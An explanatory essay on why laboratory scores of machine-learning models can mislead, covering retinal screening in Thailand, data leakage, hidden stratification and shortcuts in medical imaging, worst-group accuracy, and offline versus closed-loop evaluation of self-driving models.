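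The patients in the 2022 study came between December 2018 and March 2020, before the paper on the eleven clinics appeared in April 2020, so the study does not show that Google had solved the problem with the photographs in the meantime. The two results are compatible mainly because the accuracy figure measures how often the system's verdicts were right, while the nurses complained about patients for whom it gave no verdict.

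A hypothetical clinic photographs 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The system cannot grade 20% of the photographs, with the same rate among sick and healthy patients. On the rest, it has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the 2022 study.

| Patients counted | Sick patients referred | Healthy patients referred |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with gradable photographs | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 720 (5%) |
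| Everyone, if the clinic sends ungradable cases home | 73 of 100 (73%) | 33 of 900 (4%) |
| Everyone, if the clinic refers ungradable cases | 93 of 100 (93%) | 213 of 900 (24%) |

The model is the same in each row. Sending ungradable cases home leaves 27 sick patients without a referral instead of 7. Referring them all is safe, but healthy patients then make more than six times as many needless trips. (If sick patients are more likely to have ungradable photographs, sending those cases home is even worse than the table shows.)

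The Thai programme chose to refer patients with ungradable photographs. In the 2022 study, it referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinal disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. The study's accuracy figures imply that about 16% of patients had sight-threatening disease and that the system flagged about 19%. If those figures hold for all the patients, roughly 13% were referred for another reason, such as milder disease or a bad photograph. The study also excluded some people before the system assessed them, including those whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

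The camera and the pupils matter as well as the room. According to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, handheld cameras and undilated pupils have reportedly cut the share of gradable photographs by about 20%. If a health service replaced its fixed cameras with handheld ones, its model could remain 95% accurate but give fewer usable results.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the 2022 study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept the accuracy figures but call several of the expected benefits unproven, such as patients being more likely to follow up a referral they receive on the spot. They also point out that specialists may not have the capacity to see the extra patients. This is a reasonable concern in a country with one retinal specialist for every 22,500 people with diabetes.

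### When test answers leak into training

The laboratory score can also be wrong for the data it describes. Data leakage occurs when training includes information from the test set or about the answers. In Epic's first sepsis model, the answers leaked through antibiotic orders. In a retinal data set, if a developer splits the photographs at random, many patients will have one eye in the training set and the other in the test set. A model can then do well partly by recognising patients, which doesn't help it with new ones. Splitting by patient prevents this. Woody Bledsoe's early test of handwriting recognition had the same protection, because the writers in his test set were not the ones in his training set.

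In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reran studies that predict civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. The papers contained leakage, and when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

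In one of those papers, the leak came from filling in missing values, a routine step before training. Suppose nobody knows a country's income for a certain year, and a program fills the gap with a typical value from similar rows of the table. If the program does this before the table is split, values from the test rows end up in the training rows and vice versa. If it also uses whether a war broke out to decide which rows are similar, the filled-in income contains information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The model learns to use that information and gets a high score. Next year's data can't contain it, because next year's wars have not happened yet.

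Leakage and distribution shift both show up as a lower score on a new data set, but they need different remedies. Reweighting the original errors does not correct leakage, because those errors were never measured properly. The developers have to split the data again, prepare the training data without using the test data, and rescore the model.

### Decay without an error message

A team can notice that a model's score is falling only if it has the labels needed to calculate the score. When a retinal model misses a diseased eye, nobody learns of the mistake until the patient's sight gets worse, perhaps years later. The software gives no error message, because a wrong answer given with high confidence looks the same as a right one.

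Sometimes only some of the cases get labels. A mechanic opens the machines that the factory's detector flags, so she soon knows which alarms were false, but hardly anybody opens the others. If the detector's sensitivity dropped from 90% to 50%, she would find about 50 faults in 10,000 inspections instead of 90, and her records would look as though faults had become rarer.

Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the probability that a model assigns to its answer. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 labelled validation cases right. ATC finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 780 of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.7, it estimates that accuracy has fallen to 78%. Another method compares average confidence on the old and new data. A third, called Agreement, measures how often a model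 gives the same answers as other models, on the theory that models with high accuracy tend to agree. Other methods alter an image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes.

All of these methods can detect a drop in accuracy only if it shows in the model's inputs or outputs. If the shift changes the correct answers but not the inputs, the model gives the same answers with the same confidence as before, and the estimated accuracy stays at 90% however many answers are now wrong.

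In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. They counted a method as effective on a data set if the correlation was above 0.7.

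| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (small images with artificial noise and blur) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 (the remade ImageNet test) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam (animals at new camera locations) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from another hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays from the subgroup with the worst results) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

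*Rank correlations reported by Yu and colleagues.*

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but the results are slightly more mixed. Only four methods were effective on one other collection of artificially corrupted images and only two on another, while nine were effective on photographs with natural changes of background. The failures on hospital images and camera traps are still serious. On Camelyon17, using Agreement to choose among the models would tend to select the worse ones.

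The methods did worst on subgroups for which the models had learned a misleading shortcut. For example, many models had learned to associate blond hair with women and misclassified blond men with high confidence, so confidence scores are a poor way to detect such errors.

Even a high rank correlation is limited evidence of safety, because an estimate that was 15 points too high for every model would still rank them perfectly. The near-perfect result on the remade ImageNet test is also less impressive because the old test scores already put the models in almost the right order without any special method. A clinic with one model needs to know whether its accuracy is still 95% or has fallen to 80%, which a ranking can't show.

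The alternative is to pay for some labels. If a specialist grades 200 recent photographs chosen at random and the model is right about 80% of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has taken place. Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely. At the base rate of the 2022 Thai study, only about 32 of the 200 patients would have sight-threatening disease, so a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

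## How can a high average hide a dangerous failure?

Grading a random sample of recent cases gives an honest estimate of a model's average accuracy, but even an exact average leaves open which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a fault detector is right about 99% of ordinary cases but only 20% of cases with one dangerous type of fault, which makes up 1% of the total. Its accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.20 \approx 98.2\%.$$

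In 10,000 inspections it makes 179 mistakes, and 80 of them are among the 100 dangerous cases. Getting every dangerous case right would raise the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Cutting the error rate on ordinary cases from 1% to 0.1% would raise it by 0.9 points, so a team that only wants a better score has slightly more to gain from the ordinary cases. (The same arithmetic applies to driving data, most of which are uneventful.)

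### Collapsed lungs with the drain already in place

A model's performance on dangerous cases is easy to calculate if somebody has recorded which cases are dangerous, but often nobody has. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and need different treatment. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for such unrecognised subgroups, which can affect a model's performance without showing up in its overall score.

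One example is the collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A network trained on a public collection of chest X-rays detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed one. The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and the PPV was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

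Of the collapsed lungs in the test set, 80% had a drain. Those patients were already receiving treatment, so an alarm would tell their doctors nothing new. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and in an emergency department where new patients have no drains yet, 0.77 is a better guide to the model's performance than 0.87. (If all three AUROCs came from the same set of X-rays without a collapsed lung, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, or 0.91. The comparison groups therefore probably differed.)

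A much better model, which detected hip fractures, had a milder version of the problem. It had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. It found every moderately displaced fracture, but a doctor would probably have spotted those without help.

Poor performance on a subgroup can be harmless. On X-rays of arms and legs, a third model had an AUROC of 0.91 for abnormalities in general but 0.76 for worn joints. One likely reason is that only 60% of the worn joints had originally been labeled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this matters to patients, since worn joints are rarely an unexpected or urgent finding.

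### Shortcuts

The chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not what the model is supposed to detect. Training leads the model to use any feature that improves its predictions, whether that is the edge of a collapsed lung or the drain.

A model that relies on a shortcut can get a respectable score without detecting any signs of disease. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of them show pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A model that recognised only which hospital took the picture, perhaps from the lettering in the corner, would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the pooled images but 0.5, no better than chance, within either hospital.

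Testing the model on images from a hospital that supplied no training data can reveal such a problem. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and found that performance varied between hospital systems.

A good result at an outside hospital does not rule out a shortcut, though. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Using explanation techniques, which estimate what in an image a model's answer depends on, they found that the networks relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease. These networks failed at new hospitals, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data is not enough to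 establish that a model uses the right features. For example, if a second hospital also X-rays most patients with collapsed lungs after inserting the drain, a model that detects drains will do well there too.

According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, known shortcuts in chest X-rays include the patient's position and text on the image. The paper adds that more training data do not necessarily help. This makes sense, because more images from the same sources repeat the same coincidences.

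Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If the sharpness network can tell the COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic model could learn to use sharpness too. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. The method detects only shortcuts that someone has built a network to test for.

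### Equal scores from different rules

If every X-ray of a collapsed lung in the data showed a chest drain and no other X-ray did, a model that detected drains and a model that detected collapsed lungs would both score 100%. The data would not determine which model training produced, so the result could depend on the network's design or its random starting values. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. Models with equal scores on held-out data can behave differently under stress tests, which use altered or unusual data to expose such differences.

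In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks to detect breast cancer tumours in images of tissue from some hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital that stained and scanned its tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, no better than chance, so nobody could have told from the original scores which models would fail there.

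The spread remained large after the team averaged ten training runs for each type of model, so luck in training cannot fully explain it. Altering the training images at random reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. Another possible cause is that images from one slide look alike, so a large test set may contain far fewer independent examples than images. In an experiment with ordinary photographs, filling the test set with altered copies of a few images made the results more variable.

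### When a better score does carry over

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For most of the shifts they examined, the points lay close to a straight line, but the tissue images were an exception. The researchers measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 when every point is on the line.

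| Familiar data | New data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A remade test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The remade ImageNet test | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models first trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

The line is usually below the diagonal, so nearly all models lose accuracy on the new data, but the models that were better on the original data are still better on the new data. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples generally moved it along the line rather than off it.

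Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. Suppose each case is a point in $d$ dimensions, and the two classes are clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear model with coefficients $\theta$, scaled to length 1, has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new data, the centres move to $\pm(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Then

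$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is nearly zero and all the models lie on one line. The plots use the same $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, which stretches differences near 100%. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data will have about 88% on the new data, and one with 99% will have about 95%.

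The explanation assumes that the shift $\Delta$ is unrelated to what the models learned. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knew the models could choose a shift that breaks the line. A hospital can cause such a shift by accident if it takes its X-rays before inserting any drains, because the images then lack the feature the models use. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data.

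### Subsets where the better models do worse

Some researchers took the straight lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* by examining results within the new data. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell normal images from abnormal ones, tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth, and recorded which images each model got right.

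The team then searched for a subset of the new images on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. They ran the search with some of the models and checked the result on others. They repeated this for several data sets, with up to 4,200 models each, and counted the relationship as reversed if the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset was −0.3 or lower.

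| New data | Correlation, all new data | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
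| Camera traps | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

*Percentages calculated from the subset sizes that Salaudeen and colleagues report. One of their figures gives −0.60 instead of −0.46 for the chest X-rays.*

Any search for a bad subset will find something, so the reversed subset needs to be compared with random ones. Random subsets of the same size, 55,000 chest X-rays, had a correlation of 0.84. The reversal also persisted when the team searched with one family of network designs and tested the result on another, although its strength changed.

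Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold for rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models. Their results support this for five of the seven rows. In the other two, the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so models that did better overall still tended to do better on those subsets.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, puts the finding more strongly in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.46 is too weak to support that claim for three quarters of the X-rays. But in a smaller subset of 30,000 images, 42% of the total, both correlations were −0.99, so the ranking of the models was almost exactly reversed.

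How can a model be better overall and worse for most patients? Imagine two models at a new hospital with 1,000 patients.

| | Correct among 750 patients | Correct among the other 250 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 (80%) | 150 (60%) | 75.0% |
| Model B | 585 (78%) | 200 (80%) | 78.5% |

Model B is slightly less accurate on three quarters of the patients and much more accurate on the rest. It is still the right choice if all mistakes are equally bad, but it may not be if the 15 extra mistakes are missed emergencies. The correlations alone do not show how much accuracy the better models lose on a subset.

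So the two studies are compatible. Accuracy on familiar data often predicts which model will have the higher average accuracy on new data. But even when the two averages are highly correlated, accuracy on familiar data can be a bad guide to which model will do better on a large part of the new data.

It is also hard to tell which images belong to a reversed subset. One camera-trap subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, like the training data. Among the chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung's lining or an enlarged central chest area. But 39% of the images in the large X-ray subset were normal, compared with 38% in the full collection, so a hospital could not have identified the subset by that label.

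The reversal did not appear in vision-language models that had no specific training for these tasks. Their accuracies on the familiar data and on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations of at least 0.62. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against taking this as evidence of robustness, since both sets of images may have been equally new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

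### Worst-group accuracy

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich explains in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that safety engineers worry about the worst case, while machine learning researchers have generally focused on the average. One compromise is to calculate accuracy separately for each group of cases and report the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. The fault detector with 98.2% overall accuracy has a worst-group accuracy of 20%.

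Developers can also train for it. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples, whereas a method called GroupDRO minimises the average penalty in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\,\big|\,\text{group } g\big].$$

The formula requires a list of groups. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), newer methods need fewer group labels, for example because they concentrate on cases that are hard for the model, but the failures that matter to patients do not always match the information hospitals record. Comparing only the obvious groups, such as racial groups, can miss a failure. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested models that classify regions of mammograms and found that neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. The models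 did miss more cases of architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern in the tissue, even after adjustment for race, density and age.

Software can suggest subgroups by clustering cases that the network represents similarly. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on cases of collapsed lung, 84% of the cases in the cluster with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many. On the arm and leg X-rays, the same method hardly separated the subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make a network ignore irrelevant variation, so differences in how a hospital took its images may not show up in the clusters, even if they cause errors.

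Small groups also give imprecise scores. Yu and colleagues report that the worst-scoring group in a popular collection of celebrity portraits has only 180 test images, although the training set has 162,770. For the 38 subtle hip fractures, the measured sensitivity of 90% is compatible with a true value from about 76% to 96%. Picking out the lowest score from many small groups adds a downward bias. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 cases per group, the lowest score will be just over 81% on average. Confidence intervals for each group, which *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends for cancer pathology, make such flukes easier to recognise.

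Improving the worst group can lower the average, and the worst-group score gives no indication of whether that is worthwhile.

| | Ordinary cases | Dangerous cases | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99% | 20% | 98.2% | 20% |
| Retrained detector | 97% | 90% | 96.9% | 90% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A coin toss has better worst-group accuracy than the original detector, although it would get half of all cases wrong. The retrained detector is a more realistic alternative. In 10,000 inspections, it makes 198 more mistakes on ordinary cases than the original and 70 fewer on dangerous ones. It is therefore the better choice if a mistake on a dangerous case does more than 2.8 times as much harm as one on an ordinary case.

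## Why does low prediction error not guarantee safe driving?

A model that steers a car influences its own next input, unlike a model that reads X-rays, whose answer about one image doesn't change the next. If the driving model turns the wheel slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from further left, and the model has to steer correctly from there. Stored recordings don't show this effect, because the next image in a recording depends on what the human driver did, not on the model's output.

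### Copying a human driver

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to build a self-driving car. In a modular system, one program finds the objects around the car, another plans a path past them, and a third controls the steering and brakes. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network makes the main driving decisions, usually by turning camera images into steering and speed commands.

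Most end-to-end networks learn by imitation. Developers record camera images while a person drives and label each image with what the driver did at that moment, such as the steering angle. They then train the network on these labeled images with ordinary supervised learning. A small network called ALVINN learned to follow lanes on public roads this way in the late 1980s.

In an offline evaluation, developers compare the model's steering with the human driver's on held-out recordings and report the mean absolute or mean squared error. In a closed-loop evaluation, they let the model drive in a simulator or on a road and count completed trips and collisions.

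Offline error is an unreliable measure of safety even for a single image. Suppose the human driver passes a parked van with one metre to spare. A model that would leave 1.5 metres and a model that would leave half a metre have the same error, but only the second is likely to hit an opening door.

The bigger problem is that the recordings contain few images from the edge of the road and few examples of how to get back, because people mostly drive near the middle of their lane. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the usual line, where the image differs slightly from the training data and the next error is likely to be larger. The model's own steering causes this distribution shift.

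### How much can small errors cost?

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive consists of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (wrong). Let $\epsilon$ be the share of steps on which the model's action differs from the expert's in the situations that the expert's driving leads to. That is what an offline test measures. The expected total cost $J$ of a drive then satisfies

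$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

If errors did not compound, the extra cost would be at most $T\epsilon$.

If $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the model agrees with the expert on 99.99% of the recorded images. At ten decisions a second, a 100-second drive has $T = 1{,}000$ decisions. If errors did not compound, the model would make $1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1$ wrong decisions per drive, or an average of one every ten drives. The bound allows up to $1{,}000^2 \times 0.0001 = 100$ per drive.

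The extra factor of $T$ arises because one mistake can lead to errors at every later step. Suppose the model never recovers from a mistake, because every situation after it is unfamiliar. Only about one drive in ten still contains a first mistake, but that mistake comes halfway through on average and makes the remaining 500 or so steps wrong. Across all drives, this averages 48 wrong steps per drive. The average reaches the full 100 only if the mistakes come as early as possible. For example, an average error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps could consist of a 10% error rate on the first step and none on the others. One drive in ten would then have 1,000 wrong steps, an average of 100 per drive.

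| What happens after a mistake | Offline error | Wrong steps per drive |
|---|---|---|
| The model recovers at once | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| It never recovers, and mistakes are equally likely at every step | 0.01% | 48 |
| It never recovers, and every mistake comes on the first step | 0.01% | 100 |

On a drive twice as long, the first figure would double to 0.2 and the last would quadruple to 400.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks reach the bound, but most driving leaves more room for error. A car that drifts ten centimetres can usually get back, and Tampuu and colleagues say that imitation works quite well for simple tasks such as lane following. The bound therefore does not predict how often a model will crash. It does mean that nobody can tell from an offline error of 0.01% alone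 whether the model makes one wrong decision or 1,000 in ten drives.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to show the model what to do after it has gone wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the developers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives, perhaps with the expert taking over some of the time, and the system records the situations it gets into.
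3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
4. The developers add the new examples to all the old ones, train a new model and go back to step 2.

After a few rounds, the training data include the edge of the road and the way back to the middle. With enough rounds, and if some model can do well on all the situations collected, the guarantee improves to roughly

$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\epsilon,$$

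where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert would always be back on course with no more than five bad steps, $u$ is 5, and the figures from the example give at most 0.5 wrong steps per drive instead of 100. On a mountain road where one wrong turn ends the trip, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

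This formula also defines $\epsilon$ differently, as the error rate in the situations that the model's own driving leads to, so measuring it requires letting the model drive.

Letting a half-trained model drive on a real road is dangerous, and hiring an expert to label its mistakes is expensive. Tampuu and colleagues list several alternatives. Developers can mount two extra cameras, one angled left and one angled right, so that their images look as if the car had turned off course, and label those images with the steering that would correct it. They can get the same effect by shifting or rotating ordinary images. They can also randomly disturb the steering while the expert drives, which forces the expert to demonstrate recoveries, though this may be too risky outside a simulator. In simulation, a program that knows the exact position of everything can replace the human expert and label situations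 for as long as the developers like.

### Forty-five models in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) were among the first to measure how well offline error predicts driving in practice, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 models to predict a human-style steering angle in CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather. The models controlled only the steering, while an expert program that had access to the map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian operated the accelerator and brake.

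The researchers scored each model at several stages of training, both offline and by its success rate in 25 trips through a town not in the training data. Then they kept the half with the best offline scores and calculated the correlation between offline score and success rate. For mean squared error, the correlation was 0.39 (ignoring the sign, since a lower error should go with more successful trips). Leaving out the worse half probably lowered the correlation, because very inaccurate models also drive badly. But a developer choosing a model for a car would leave them out too.

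Some individual results went the wrong way.

| Models compared | Mean squared error | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5 hours of driving, familiar town | 0.0005 | 60% |
| Trained on 25 hours of driving, familiar town | 0.0007 | 76% |
| Ordinary training data, new town | 0.0065 | 36% |
| Training data with extra weight on turns, new town | 0.0066 | 56% |

With 25 trips per model, a gap of 16 or 20 percentage points is four or five trips, so the difference in any one of these pairs could be due to chance. A more robust comparison covers six design choices, such as the amount of data or the depth of the network, in each of the two towns. Choosing the option with the lowest mean squared error gave the model that drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, compared with about four expected from picking at random.

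Codevilla and colleagues found two ways to make offline evaluation more informative, one of which was to change the test data. When they added random disturbances to the expert's steering in the test recordings, the correlation between offline results and driving performance rose from 0.39 to 0.54. When they added images from two side cameras, it reached 0.77. Developers use the same techniques in training, and they help in testing for the same reason, because they add situations away from the expert's path.

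The other way was to change the metric. Plain absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, and two metrics that ignore small deviations had slightly higher correlations. *Quantized classification error* (0.65) sorts every steering angle into left, straight or right and counts how often the model's category differs from the expert's. *Thresholded relative error* (0.64) counts how often the model's angle is off by more than a set percentage of the expert's.

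Two of the models had similar offline accuracy, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip. Their steering predictions looked about equally good when plotted over time. The model that crashed sometimes made a large, brief error in a turn. Such an error hardly changes the average error over hours of driving, but it makes the car hit a wall.

Turns are also where models differ most on real roads. Codevilla and colleagues rescored three existing models on 1,816 dashboard videos, in which each model had to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The best model was right 83.3% of the time and the worst 78.0%. In turns the figures were 50.7% and 32.4%. (None of these models drove a car in the study, so it remains open which of them would have driven well.)

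### Harder routes and a newer metric

The 2018 tests used simple towns and left out the accelerator and brake. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the experiment with newer models that controlled the steering, accelerator and brake, on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. It measured driving mainly by CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions, red-light violations and other infractions. A car that completes 80% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40%.

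| Offline metric | 2018: correlation with success rate | 2025: correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized classification error | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | – | 0.69 |

The two metrics that did best in 2018 did much worse on the harder routes. Both measure only steering, so a model that steers perfectly but fails to brake for a pedestrian would still score well. For the first metric, Aich and colleagues also set the boundary between "straight" and "turning" at half the steering range, so most frames probably counted as straight for both the model and the expert.

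Their own metric gives more weight to errors where the model is unsure. To measure uncertainty, they run the model several times on the same image, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and calculate how much its answers vary. The answers should nearly agree on an empty straight road, so an error there hardly counts, but they may vary widely at a busy junction, where the same error counts for much more. The metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with about 0.61 for the best older metric.

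The 0.69 correlation may overstate how well the metric predicts driving performance. The 82 models were variants of one design, and the researchers created some by switching off 10% to 30% of a network while it drove. This could both worsen a network's driving and make its outputs vary more, which would inflate the correlation. That can't fully explain the result, because the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73 when they used the uncertainty weights from one fixed model for all the others. The metric also combines several errors using proportions the researchers optimized, so it may work less well on models that weren't used to choose them. Even if the correlation is accurate, 0.69 accounts for less than half of the variation in driving scores (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

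Simulators simplify friction, light and much else, so Aich and colleagues also tested small vehicles in the real world. On a level floor with constant lighting, a small robot car had to deal with traffic lights and toy robots and dinosaurs that crossed its path. The uncertainty-weighted error predicted all five measures of driving better than the other metrics did. Outdoors, on a plaza, a converted radio-controlled car drove a longer route over uneven ground, with five turns and three crossing pedestrians. The weighted error was still the best predictor of whether the car finished, but the plain absolute error of steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. The ranking of offline metrics therefore changed between the two tests, neither of which involved a full-sized car in traffic.

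### Good scores without looking at the road

A model can score well offline without any camera input. Aich and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which a simple model of this kind was competitive on a leaderboard that used offline metrics.

A car travelling straight at 50 km/h will probably be doing much the same two seconds later. A model that knows only the car's own motion can therefore predict the human driver's path well in most recordings. It fails when a child runs into the road, but a typical recording contains no such moment. If the same model controlled the car in a closed-loop test with traffic, it would soon crash.

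Full simulation takes a lot of resources and is never fully realistic, so some benchmarks simulate only part of the scene. NAVSIM, from 2024, starts from real sensor recordings. The model plans a path, and the software moves the car along it for a short time, checking for collisions, progress and comfort. According to Aich and colleagues, its scores agree better with closed-loop driving than plain distance errors do. But the other road users do not react to the car. If the model merges in front of a truck whose driver would have slowed down, the truck still follows its recorded path. The simulated stretch is also too short for small errors to build up. When Aich and colleagues tried NAVSIM's score on their CARLA routes, it correlated with driving much less well than their own metric did.

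The same gap has appeared in household robots that act without instructions, for example by fetching things their owner is about to need. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, note that researchers usually test such robots against a fixed record of what a person did, but a real person would change plans after finding that the robot had already put the milk away. They built a closed-loop test in which a language model plays a person who adapts to the robot. Earlier methods that had scored well on fixed records did badly in this test, and some caused more work than they saved. Their own method did much better, though they designed both the method and the test, and a language model is an imperfect substitute for a real person.

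### Scattered and persistent errors

The average prediction error on an offline dataset doesn't depend on the order of the images, but on the road the order of the errors matters a great deal. Codevilla and colleagues note that random steering noise makes a car wobble slightly around the right path, whereas a steady error in one direction eventually causes a crash.

If two cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and each is always one degree off its intended direction, both have a mean absolute error of one degree. Suppose the first car's error switches sides every tenth of a second. That car never strays more than about 3.5 centimetres. If the second car's error is always to the left and nothing corrects it, the car is 3.5 metres off course after ten seconds, which is about the width of a lane.

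One metric in the 2018 study added up errors over successive frames to capture their cumulative effect, but it did not predict driving success any better than plain absolute error. One possible reason is that the recording always shows the road from the expert's position. It therefore can't show whether a model with a slight bias to the left would correct its drift when it was actually driving.

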